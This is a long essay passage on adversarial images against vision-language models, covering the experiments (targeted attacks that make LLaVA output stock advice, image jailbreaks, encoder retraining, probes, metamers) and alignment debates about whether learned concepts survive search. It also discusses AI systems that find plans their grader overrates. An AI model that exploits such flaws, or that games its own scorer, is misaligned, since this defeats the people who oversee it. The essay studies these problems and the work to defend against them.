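The number of choices an attacker has helps explain why a gradient search over pixels succeeds so easily. It is little evidence of which concepts the network has, because an attacker who can adjust thousands of pixels can fake an alien texture as easily as disturb an unsteady measurement of the neck.

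A fairer comparison of visual and verbal concepts would attack both in the same VLM, with the same kind of access. Researchers could give the model either a photograph of an ostrich or the word "ostrich", then change the vectors that represent it by the same small amount relative to their ordinary variation. If the model described an elephant about equally often in both cases, its visual concept would be no more fragile than its verbal one. If only the photograph's vectors were vulnerable, the number of pixels couldn't be the reason, because the attack wouldn't change any pixels.

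The number of perturbations that work doesn't explain why attacks transfer between models, and on its own it might even predict less transfer. When very many perturbations fool one model, separate searches have little reason to settle on the same one. Tarasov and colleagues saw something like this within a single model. Searches from the same starting point with different learning rates found equally good vectors nearly at right angles to each other. Misrecognition often transfers and image jailbreaks mostly don't, even though both attacks can change the same pixels, so the difference has to come from what the models have in common.

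The count also doesn't explain why people resist these changes. At 8/255, the ostrich photograph has about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ permitted versions, for people and models alike. Some of those versions might make people see an elephant, but the ones researchers have found by searching on ordinary networks mislead many models and hardly any people. Since both receive the same pixels, the difference must come from how they process them.

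## Fluent descriptions and the visual encodings beneath them

People can read a VLM's description of a picture but not its encoder's vectors. When the model describes a street much as a person would, they may infer that the encoder captured what a person sees. Several experiments test that inference by changing the encoder or examining its vectors directly.

### Replacing only the encoder

If the weakness behind adversarial images lies in the encoder, a VLM with a steadier encoder and the same language model should be harder to fool. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with a CLIP encoder. They trained a copy $\phi$ of the original encoder $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$ to minimize

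$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where $x$ is a picture and $z$ an altered version of it. The copy must give every slightly altered picture nearly the same vector that the original encoder gives the unaltered one. This is a form of adversarial training without labels. Because the vectors keep their old format, the language model can use them without retraining. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP had needed.

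The researchers then attacked LLaVA with full access to its weights. In the targeted attacks, they tried to make LLaVA output an exact text, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They tested each of six texts on 25 pictures. In the untargeted attacks, they tried to make LLaVA's captions and answers worse in any way.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Score, no attack | Score, untargeted 4/255 | Targeted success, 4/255 |
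|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Retrained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 2% |
| Retrained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 0% |

The score averages two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. Replacing the encoder stopped the targeted attacks almost completely, but untargeted ones still cut the model's score by more than half. The new encoder also lost some detail. With the original encoder, LLaVA described one photograph as two horses in the snow, but with the encoder retrained at 4/255 it mentioned only one horse.

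*Sim-CLIP* (2024) describes a similar method and also reports that the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 100% to 0% at 4/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues made a newer VLM much more robust by retraining only the encoder of its image tokenizer. Outside researchers can't make this change in GPT or Claude, because they don't have the weights.

These results don't show that the encoder was the only weak part. Every change to the pixels passes through the encoder, so a steadier one also protects a language model that has weaknesses of its own. For example, in Schlarmann and colleagues' jailbreak test, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 prompts without an attack and to 24 with an image jailbreak at 16/255. With the encoder retrained at 4/255, the number rose only from 13 to 15. But a model that complies with a harmful request, or gives stock advice when shown a photograph of a train,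 isn't making a mistake about what the picture shows, because it isn't faithfully describing anything.

The altered ostrich image is better evidence that the language model accurately describes a redirected encoding. Nie and colleagues computed the perturbation using only encoders, so it could not have been tailored to any particular language model, yet nineteen VLMs described the same elephant ride.

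A transfer test by Schlarmann and colleagues also supports this. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open VLM, use the same CLIP encoder but different language models. Pictures computed to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's score on one captioning test from about 115 to 25.5. When LLaVA used the encoder retrained at 2/255, it scored 115.9 on the same pictures.

### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

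The altered and unaltered ostrich look alike to people but have very different embeddings. Images that look different to people can also have nearly the same embedding, even without an attack. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched large photograph collections for what they call CLIP-blind pairs, whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

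They chose 150 pairs and wrote simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, so guessing would score 25%. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 38.7%, and most of the other models scored below 25%. A model can score worse than guessing because, when it can't tell the two pictures apart, it tends to give the same answer for both and gets no credit.

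Four people answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would have got about 92% of the pairs right.

The GPT-4V score is out of date, but the explanation for the failures may still apply to encoders trained the same way. CLIP learns from captions, which rarely mention which way a dog is facing. Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including direction, number and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models and more training data clearly helped with only two types, color and the state of an object.

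The researchers also interleaved DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's in an early version of LLaVA, which raised its score from 5.5% to 16.7% without reducing its ability to follow instructions.

They also found that VLMs tended to do badly on the same types of difference as CLIP. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. With nine types, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.49 to 0.97 and −0.45 to 0.81, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

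CLIP-blind pairs are evidence that the encoder misses details people notice, but not that it relies on features invisible to them. An encoder that ignores which way a dog faces may still recognize the dog by its ears and muzzle. The pairs also come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often CLIP confuses ordinary photographs.

### Lines, circles and unused information

Tong and colleagues blamed the encoder for these failures. Other experiments put more of the blame on the language model.

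In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues built BlindTest, a benchmark of seven tasks that they expected people to solve perfectly. In one task, the model has to say whether two circles overlap, and in another, how many times two lines cross. Four commercial models averaged 58.1%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.8%. Longer reasoning didn't help the two models they tested it on.

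Some errors matched familiar pictures. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted an arrangement of more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, apparently because the circles resembled the Olympic logo. Models also counted a grid's rows and columns much more accurately when its cells contained words, as the cells of tables usually do.

Developers have replaced all four models since, so these scores aren't evidence about current ones. A more lasting result concerns where the information went. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues took two small open VLMs and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the encoder's vectors. They compared its answers with the VLM's own:

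| VLM and encoder | Task | Guessing | Probe on the encoder | VLM's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, CLIP | Line crossings | 33.3% | 99.5% | 33.1% |
| Phi-3.5, CLIP | Two circles | 50.0% | 99.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, SigLIP | Line crossings | 33.3% | 100% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, SigLIP | Two circles | 50.0% | 100% | 83.6% |

The vectors evidently contained the answer, and probes placed after the projection did just as well. The language model also made a large difference. The biggest version of LLaVA-OneVision has the same encoder as the smallest but a far larger language model, and it scored 45.9% on the whole benchmark, compared with 18.8% for the smallest.

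But the comparison favors the encoder, because the probes were trained on thousands of labeled pictures of exactly these lines and circles. A probe trained only on circles that were far apart or overlapped a lot did badly on circles that nearly touched. The encoder may therefore contain the information in a form that only a system that has learned to extract it can use.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found the same pattern on harder tasks, such as judging depth or matching a marked point in one photograph to the corresponding point in another. Open VLMs often did little better than chance, although a direct readout of their encoders did much better. To find where performance was lost, the researchers probed the image vectors at every layer of the language model. The probes stayed about as accurate throughout, so the information wasn't lost between layers. Tuning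 the prompt helped only slightly.

Finally, they retrained the encoder, the projection and the language model separately. Retraining the language model gave the largest improvement, and *Hidden in plain sight* identifies the language model as the main bottleneck. This evidence is less conclusive than the probes, because a language model usually has many more weights than the other parts and so more capacity to learn a new task. Retraining it could therefore help most even if the original fault was elsewhere.

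*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that some of the language model's internal vectors are better for matching points across images than the vectors it receives. However, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Liao and colleagues showing that probes can overstate how much a VLM relies on the image unless researchers also test the model without it. This check matters most inside the language model, where information from the text can mix with information from the image.

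The two accounts of the failures are compatible. Tong and colleagues selected image pairs using the single vector that CLIP produces for a whole picture, but a typical VLM receives a separate vector for each patch. A detail nearly absent from the whole-picture vector could still be present in the patch vectors. Tong and colleagues also swapped the answer options and found that GPT-4V's score barely changed. They took this as a sign that the language model wasn't at fault, but the result mainly rules out a preference for one position in the list.

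This leaves open how much information about the ostrich remains in the attacked vectors. Researchers could train a probe to name the original object in many attacked pictures, then test it on new attacked pictures. If the probe succeeded while the VLM described only the target, that would favor the artifact reading, because the attack would have left information about the original object in the encoding while keeping it out of the language model's description.

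### When words make up for the picture

Vision-language models (VLMs) often seem to fail at visual details for which they have no word. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) compares their performance at matching things with and without names. The models did substantially better on the nameable ones, even though probes found enough information in the vectors to match both kinds. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, so they can learn to use the visual detail itself.

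This may help explain why VLM descriptions sound so human. If the model first produces a label such as "elephant", much of what it writes next can draw on what people have written about elephants. The river and treehouse platform in the descriptions of the altered ostrich image may have come partly from knowledge of elephant rides rather than from the vectors.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested whether a language model can make up for a weaker encoding. In three VLMs with CLIP encoders, they blocked parts of the attention mechanism, through which the vectors of different patches exchange information. CLIP's vectors normally contained meaningful information that the language model could use at once. When they reduced the exchange inside the encoder, the language model largely recovered the lost performance. A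 good answer can therefore come from a poor encoding, and the reverse is also possible.

Newer tests show how well a model can perform with hardly any visual encoding. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested models on estimating an object's real size from one photograph. ChatGPT 5.5 answered without the photograph, using only what it knew about such objects. It was at least as accurate as every open VLM given the photograph on one of the two sets, and as all but the two largest on the other. A model's plausible estimate of a chair's height may therefore come from general knowledge about chairs rather than from anything it measured in the photograph.

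One way to detect this is to change the picture so that the right answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does this with classic visual illusions. In a well-known one, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If someone lengthens one line, a model that has memorized the illusion may still answer that the lines are equal. Many VLMs in the study kept their answer after such changes.

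These tests cover open models or particular skills, so they don't establish how often the strongest commercial models of late 2026 fail in this way. BlindTest is still in use, for example in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), but a score on it would measure the encoder and the language model together.

### Metamers

A more direct way to study an encoding is to find different images that it represents in nearly the same way. In color science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A screen can mix red and green light to look just like pure yellow light, because the eye has only three types of cone. Similarly, a model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same internal vector in a network as a given photograph. To make one, researchers adjust the pixels of another image, usually noise, until its vector at a chosen layer nearly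 matches the photograph's. Ilyas and colleagues made their training pictures in much the same way.

A slight adversarial perturbation to an image changes its vector a lot, whereas a metamer can look completely different from the photograph and still have almost the same vector.

In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested whether people recognize such images. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), they made metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could recognize some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. Networks for recognizing spoken words gave the same result. Of the remedies the researchers tried, adversarial training helped the most, but none made the metamers fully recognizable.

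This is substantial evidence for a mismatch, since the network can't distinguish noise from a photograph of a dog at a layer close to its decision. But an encoder that reduces 150,528 pixel values to an embedding of 768 numbers has to treat many images alike. For a typical photograph, about 149,760 directions of small change leave the embedding the same. A search that starts from noise will tend to find a noisy image with the same embedding, as the searches by Salvatore and colleagues did. The result shows that images people can't recognize can share an embedding with a photograph, but not that the network ignores ears and muzzles in real photographs.

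Two later studies show how much the outcome depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free method for finding images that are far from the original photograph but still produce a similar response. When the method was applied to ordinary networks, other networks classified its late-layer images far more accurately than late-layer metamers. Ordinary metamers are therefore a poor sample of the images that produce similar responses in a layer, though this comparison didn't test how people classify the images.

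*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) searched for metamers of several networks at once by switching between the networks every few steps. These metamers could look natural and recognizable, while late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognizable. Like the averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues, this result suggests that each network combines some recognizable structure with its own quirks. Alternatively, the combined search may just make images smoother, because fine noise that suits one network rarely suits the next.

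### Objects grouped as people group them

The best evidence that models have humanlike concepts comes from similarity judgments, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object provides a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but milk may go with the third object instead if it is wine.

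From many such choices, researchers can work out a list of dimensions and give each object a score on each of them. If $x_i$ is the list of scores for object $i$, the usual model sets the probability that people pair $i$ with $j$ and reject $k$ at

$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose objects are scored on two dimensions, food and drink. Tomato scores (2, 0), milk (1, 1), wine (1, 2) and table (0, 0). Given tomato, milk and table, the model predicts that 79% of people will pair tomato with milk. If wine replaces table, it predicts that only 21% will, and that 58% will pair milk with wine. Fitting the scores to millions of choices shows which dimensions people seem to use.

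The largest set of human choices comes from the THINGS project. It contains 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

Changde Du and colleagues applied the same method to models in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had language models and multimodal models make 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments on the 1,854 objects, and derived 66 dimensions from the judgments. The dimensions were stable, predicted further judgments, and were mostly easy to interpret. Objects also formed groups similar to the ones people make. The dimensions matched patterns of activity in several areas of the human brain, including areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share basic similarities with human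 ones but aren't identical.

This is much stronger than agreement on labels, because two systems could both call an ostrich "ostrich" and still disagree about whether it is more like a penguin or a camel. Millions of choices closely constrain these similarities, and there was no reason for the models to match people on them unless they had learned something about how people organize objects.

Brain recordings give a more mixed picture of VLMs. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports that when people saw concepts with pictures, every VLM tested matched their brain responses better than a comparable language-only model did. But the VLMs that generate fluent text matched them less well than contrastive models such as CLIP, even though the text-generating models usually do better on practical tasks.

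### How both results can be true

The similarity judgments test how a model relates ordinary objects, such as an ostrich and a penguin, once it has identified them or read their names. An adversarial perturbation interferes with the earlier step of identifying an object from pixels. A model can therefore relate objects to one another much as people do and still misidentify the object in a particular picture.

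The odd-one-out task could test this directly. Most people would presumably pick the hippopotamus as the odd one out among an ordinary ostrich, a penguin and a hippopotamus. If a VLM saw the altered ostrich instead and picked the penguin, its choice would match the one people make for an elephant. If its choices matched human choices for the target over many such sets, the attack would have given the image an encoding like that of an ordinary picture of the target. If they matched human choices for neither the source nor the target, the altered encoding would resemble an elephant's only closely enough to produce the word.

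Even on unaltered pictures, overall agreement can hide differences in how two systems recognize things. Wichmann and Geirhos recommend checking whether people and networks make mistakes on the same images, which they call error consistency. The measure compares the observed agreement $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ about which images each gets right with the agreement $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

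If a person and a network are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore agree on 82% of the images, but $\kappa$ will be 0. If they fail on exactly the same images, $\kappa$ will be 1. A high $\kappa$ on difficult photographs would be better evidence of a shared way of recognizing objects than an equally high accuracy.

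Du and colleagues also tested models that worked only from text, and these had humanlike dimensions for ostriches and elephants without any image encoder. Such dimensions can therefore come from what people write, so finding them in a VLM doesn't show that its encoder recognizes the animals by the same features people use.

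## What alignment writers infer from adversarial images

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They care whether networks learn human concepts, because an AI can't deliberately protect or produce something it has no concept of. Some of them read adversarial images as a warning that a network's concepts can be alien even when it labels ordinary photographs well. Others reply that a concept can fail on adversarial images and still be good enough to act on.

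### Concepts that many systems should share

One reason to expect shared concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the independent researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. He observes that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure are nearly all that matters at a distance. He hypothesizes that short summaries like these exist for most things, that they are the high-level concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones.

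Wentworth and David Lorell later gave the idea a mathematical form. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be separate parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a candidate summary. Given $\Lambda$, the parts should be independent of each other:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_{i}P(X_i\mid\Lambda)$$

$\Lambda$ should also be recoverable when any one part is missing. Both conditions only have to hold approximately. A bent coin's bias meets them for 1,000 flips of the coin. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one flip from the others, and 999 flips reveal the bias about as well as 1,000 do. Two observers who see different long runs of flips should therefore infer the same quantity. "Ostrich" may work similarly, since people can recognize the bird with its legs hidden.

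Adversarial images suggest a simple argument against the hypothesis:

1. If a network and a person had the same concept of an ostrich, they would agree about pictures that look almost identical to the person.
2. They disagree about many such pictures.
3. So they don't have the same concept.

The experiments strongly support the second premise. They don't bear on the first, which assumes the most demanding sense of sharing a concept. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts only approximate agreement between systems that learn from the ordinary world. His condition about missing parts doesn't imply robustness either, because it involves removing one part at a time, while a perturbation can change every part of a picture at once.

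Useful non-robust features are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A fine texture that distinguishes ostriches in millions of photographs might meet both of Wentworth's conditions. If so, it would be a natural abstraction that people don't use but that networks have converged on, as the transfer of attacks between them suggests. Wentworth could still be right that different networks converge, but his claim that the natural concepts are the human ones would be harder to defend.

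### Squiggles and shared bugs

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis worries that a network trained to recognize birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", which contains obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. Davis doubts that overfitting explains this, because a perturbation made for one network often fools others, even into the same wrong answer. If training had just found some solution that worked on the examples, each network would be like a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs elsewhere, and different hasty programs would be unlikely to have the same bug.

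The experiments support the premise that perturbations often transfer between networks, though less often when the networks differ in design. They don't establish that separately built programs rarely share a bug. In the first reply beneath the essay, a commenter disputes that claim, having the impression that people often write the same bug when they solve Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles. Another commenter points out that puzzle setters may plant traps on purpose.

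Networks could also share bugs that nobody planted. The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, for example, shared weaknesses when their data had certain correlations. So transfer between networks is evidence against bugs peculiar to one network, but not against bugs that many networks acquire in the same way.

Davis finds some encouragement in adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues used on a classifier of handwritten digits. Attacks did little damage until their Euclidean norm reached about 4, and at that size they made changes a person could understand, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4. To Davis, this network appears to see the same digits that people do. With pixel values from 0 to 1, however, a norm of 4 is enough to erase 16 fully white pixels, about a sixth of the ink in a typical digit, so attacks of that size could redraw the digit. Davis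 also notes that some meaningless speckle remained and that other kinds of attack still worked on networks trained this way.

Davis's other main example is the work of Gaziv and colleagues, who used robust networks to compute perturbations that changed what people reported seeing. The perturbations had a norm of up to 30, compared with a distance of about 130 between two typical ImageNet photographs. Davis cautiously takes the result as a clue that better methods could remove the squiggles. But the multi-resolution defense showed that recognizable perturbations don't guarantee robustness.

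The essay connects these results to a disagreement from 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expected gradient descent to leave squiggles in whatever a network learns. He doubted that, by the time people tried to build general AI, anyone would have a competitive method that left no squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

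Robust accuracy has risen with network size and data, as Christiano expected, but the curve Bartoldson and colleagues fitted levels off near 90%, even on tiny pictures. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns attackers far more capable than the gradient searches in these experiments, so a network that withstood every known attack would not refute it.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who comments beneath the essay, suspects that adversarial training treats only the symptoms. He thinks that networks rely too much on fine detail and answer confidently even when detail and overall shape conflict. Another commenter replied that the reliance on detail goes away with scale. The thread quotes a test that used pictures combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. People went by shape 96% of the time, and a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, more than any earlier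 model.

Another reply asked whether size alone had caused this improvement, since researchers had also been tuning their models for that test. The test also uses conflicts that anyone can see, so a network could do well on it and still fail on small perturbations. The commenter who defended scale accepts this. Dai's complaint about confidence seems to hold for many classifiers but less consistently for VLMs, a few of which described a mixture of the source and the target.

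### Perception as a warm-up problem

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". A robust classifier has to behave well over an exponentially large set of possible images, and more than a decade of work hasn't produced one that matches people. They conclude that building an aligned AI may be even harder, because it would have to act on human intentions over an exponentially large set of images and texts. They expect a similar mismatch in language models, where a vast number of gibberish texts probably make any given next word highly likely.

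The experiments support the premise that networks fail on some images in this huge set and that nobody has fixed the problem. That premise holds even if the measurements of perceptual manifolds are misleading. But the experiments don't show that an AI has to be right about every possible image to act as people intend. It will never encounter most possible images, and some mistakes about pictures do no harm.

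The idea of a warm-up also assumes that the two problems are alike enough for solutions to carry over. Dai's comments beneath Davis's essay give a reason to doubt this. Adversarial training relies on the rule that small changes to a picture don't change what it shows. There is no comparable rule for which changes leave a plan good. Developers could ask people about each case, but that is slow, and Dai adds that people's judgments of value may also have adversarial examples.

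Another commenter doubts that a robust classifier is possible for many of the categories people care about. A tiny change to a business plan, for example, can determine whether the business makes a profit. Someone else replies that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth to be learnable. That seems right, but learning an irregular boundary would require labels close to it on both sides, and the labels in adversarial training for images come from the assumption that no boundary is nearby.

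Vision may be an easier problem than alignment because people already agree on what is in an image. Failure in vision is a bad sign for alignment if both need the same kind of solution, but the image experiments can't show whether they do.

### Generated faces and the most facelike image

Yudkowsky also argued that human value is fragile. If someone left boredom out of an AI's values, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks human. Yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the faces on one face-generating website are oddly built. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and Grace thinks people who try to write down human values by hand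 make the same kind of mistake when they leave out boredom.

Grace infers that an AI could learn human values about as accurately as it learns faces. She thinks small differences between an AI's values and a person's might not matter, because people's values also differ from one another and she can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepts that AIs can figure out what a face is, but that if someone asks an AI for the most facelike thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face. He called this one of many objections. Another was whether anyone could get an AI to aim at a human concept at all.

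Grace has in mind a face generator, which produces typical examples, while Soares imagines a search for whatever gets the highest score, so both can be right about the same AI. Suppose a network scores faces and mistakenly gives its highest score to one candidate in a million. The chance that ten random candidates include such an error is about 1 in 100,000. With ten million candidates, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%, and the top-scoring "face" will then be an error.

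The image experiments support Soares's premise for ordinary recognizers, since the images that Salvatore and colleagues found by such a search looked like noise. A few images from the most robust networks were recognizable, so the problem doesn't affect all learned concepts equally. The experiments provide little evidence about Grace's premise, because they test networks that recognize things and her premise is about networks that generate them. Soares's objection also assumes that an AI acting on its values would look for the highest score, which the experiments don't show.

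Brains might also do badly on Soares's test, judging by the pictures that Guo and colleagues designed to excite sites in a macaque's visual cortex. But nobody has run a search for such pictures on a whole animal or a person.

Davis also cites Grace's example of generated faces. A commenter objects that generating a face only produces another sample like the training examples, so nobody would expect adversarial problems there. Someone replied that image generators also handle requests for scenes that appear in none of their training images. A generator can therefore go somewhat beyond its examples without failing, but generating such a scene still isn't a search for an extreme.

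The same thread shows how a request for a sample can turn into a search. Suppose only one in 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of button presses wins a video game. If a model is trained on a million random sequences, its training data almost certainly contains no wins. When someone asks it for a winning sequence, that data provides almost no information about what one looks like.

### Whether a concept has to survive a search

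Alex Turner accepts that learned concepts are fragile but thinks they can still be useful guides. He and Quintin Pope had developed shard theory, which treats values as many learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", where a grader is anything that scores an AI's plans. An AI that cares only about the score has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner expects it to find them, so he thinks developers shouldn't build such AIs.

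One of Turner's examples is a person who values candy. They reach for candy when they see it, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. They would still value candy if they stopped salivating at the word. Two people with slightly different concepts of candy can also both value it. Turner doubts that any part of a person's brain could correctly score every imaginable plan by how much candy it leads to, but people still get candy.

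Turner also imagines a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about whether she thinks he is working hard. A son who cares about her opinion gains from fooling her, while one who cares about working hard has no such motive and has a reason to avoid distracting thoughts. Turner argues that an AI that wanted diamonds would likewise avoid plans that merely tricked its own concept of a diamond, because those plans would yield fewer diamonds.

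His argument needs two premises. The first is that a concept that works in ordinary situations is enough to guide choices in them. The image experiments give this some support, because VLMs describe ordinary photographs well and random noise is a poor attack. The second is that an agent that cares about the thing itself won't look for inputs that fool its concept. None of the experiments tests this premise, because the researchers searched for the inputs themselves instead of giving a model a goal and observing which inputs it sought out.

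The usual answer is that a capable agent may run such a search without meaning to. If it considers many plans and picks the one that scores highest under its concept, it will tend to pick plans whose scores are too high. Davis makes this point about any function that judges actions correctly "virtually all of the time on natural inputs". Turner replies that the problem is a matter of degree. Someone choosing among three research projects may pass over the best one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it, but they will lose little. A more capable planner can consider far more options, though, and a commenter on the essay notes the economic pressure to build AIs that find solutions nobody expected.

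Training can also supply the search. In some methods, one network learns to act while a second learns to rate its actions. If people stop correcting the second network, the first can drift toward actions that get high ratings but aren't good, even without any intent to deceive.

Turner's agent also has to foresee where its concept would fail so that it can avoid those cases. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, longer reasoning made no clear difference to how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted the planted scene. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the agent could foresee such failures, because those models had to look at the picture they received, while Turner's agent chooses what to think about. But even an agent that never searches for ways to fool its own concepts can receive an input that someone else found by searching on a similar system, as happened when the commercial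 models received the altered ostrich.
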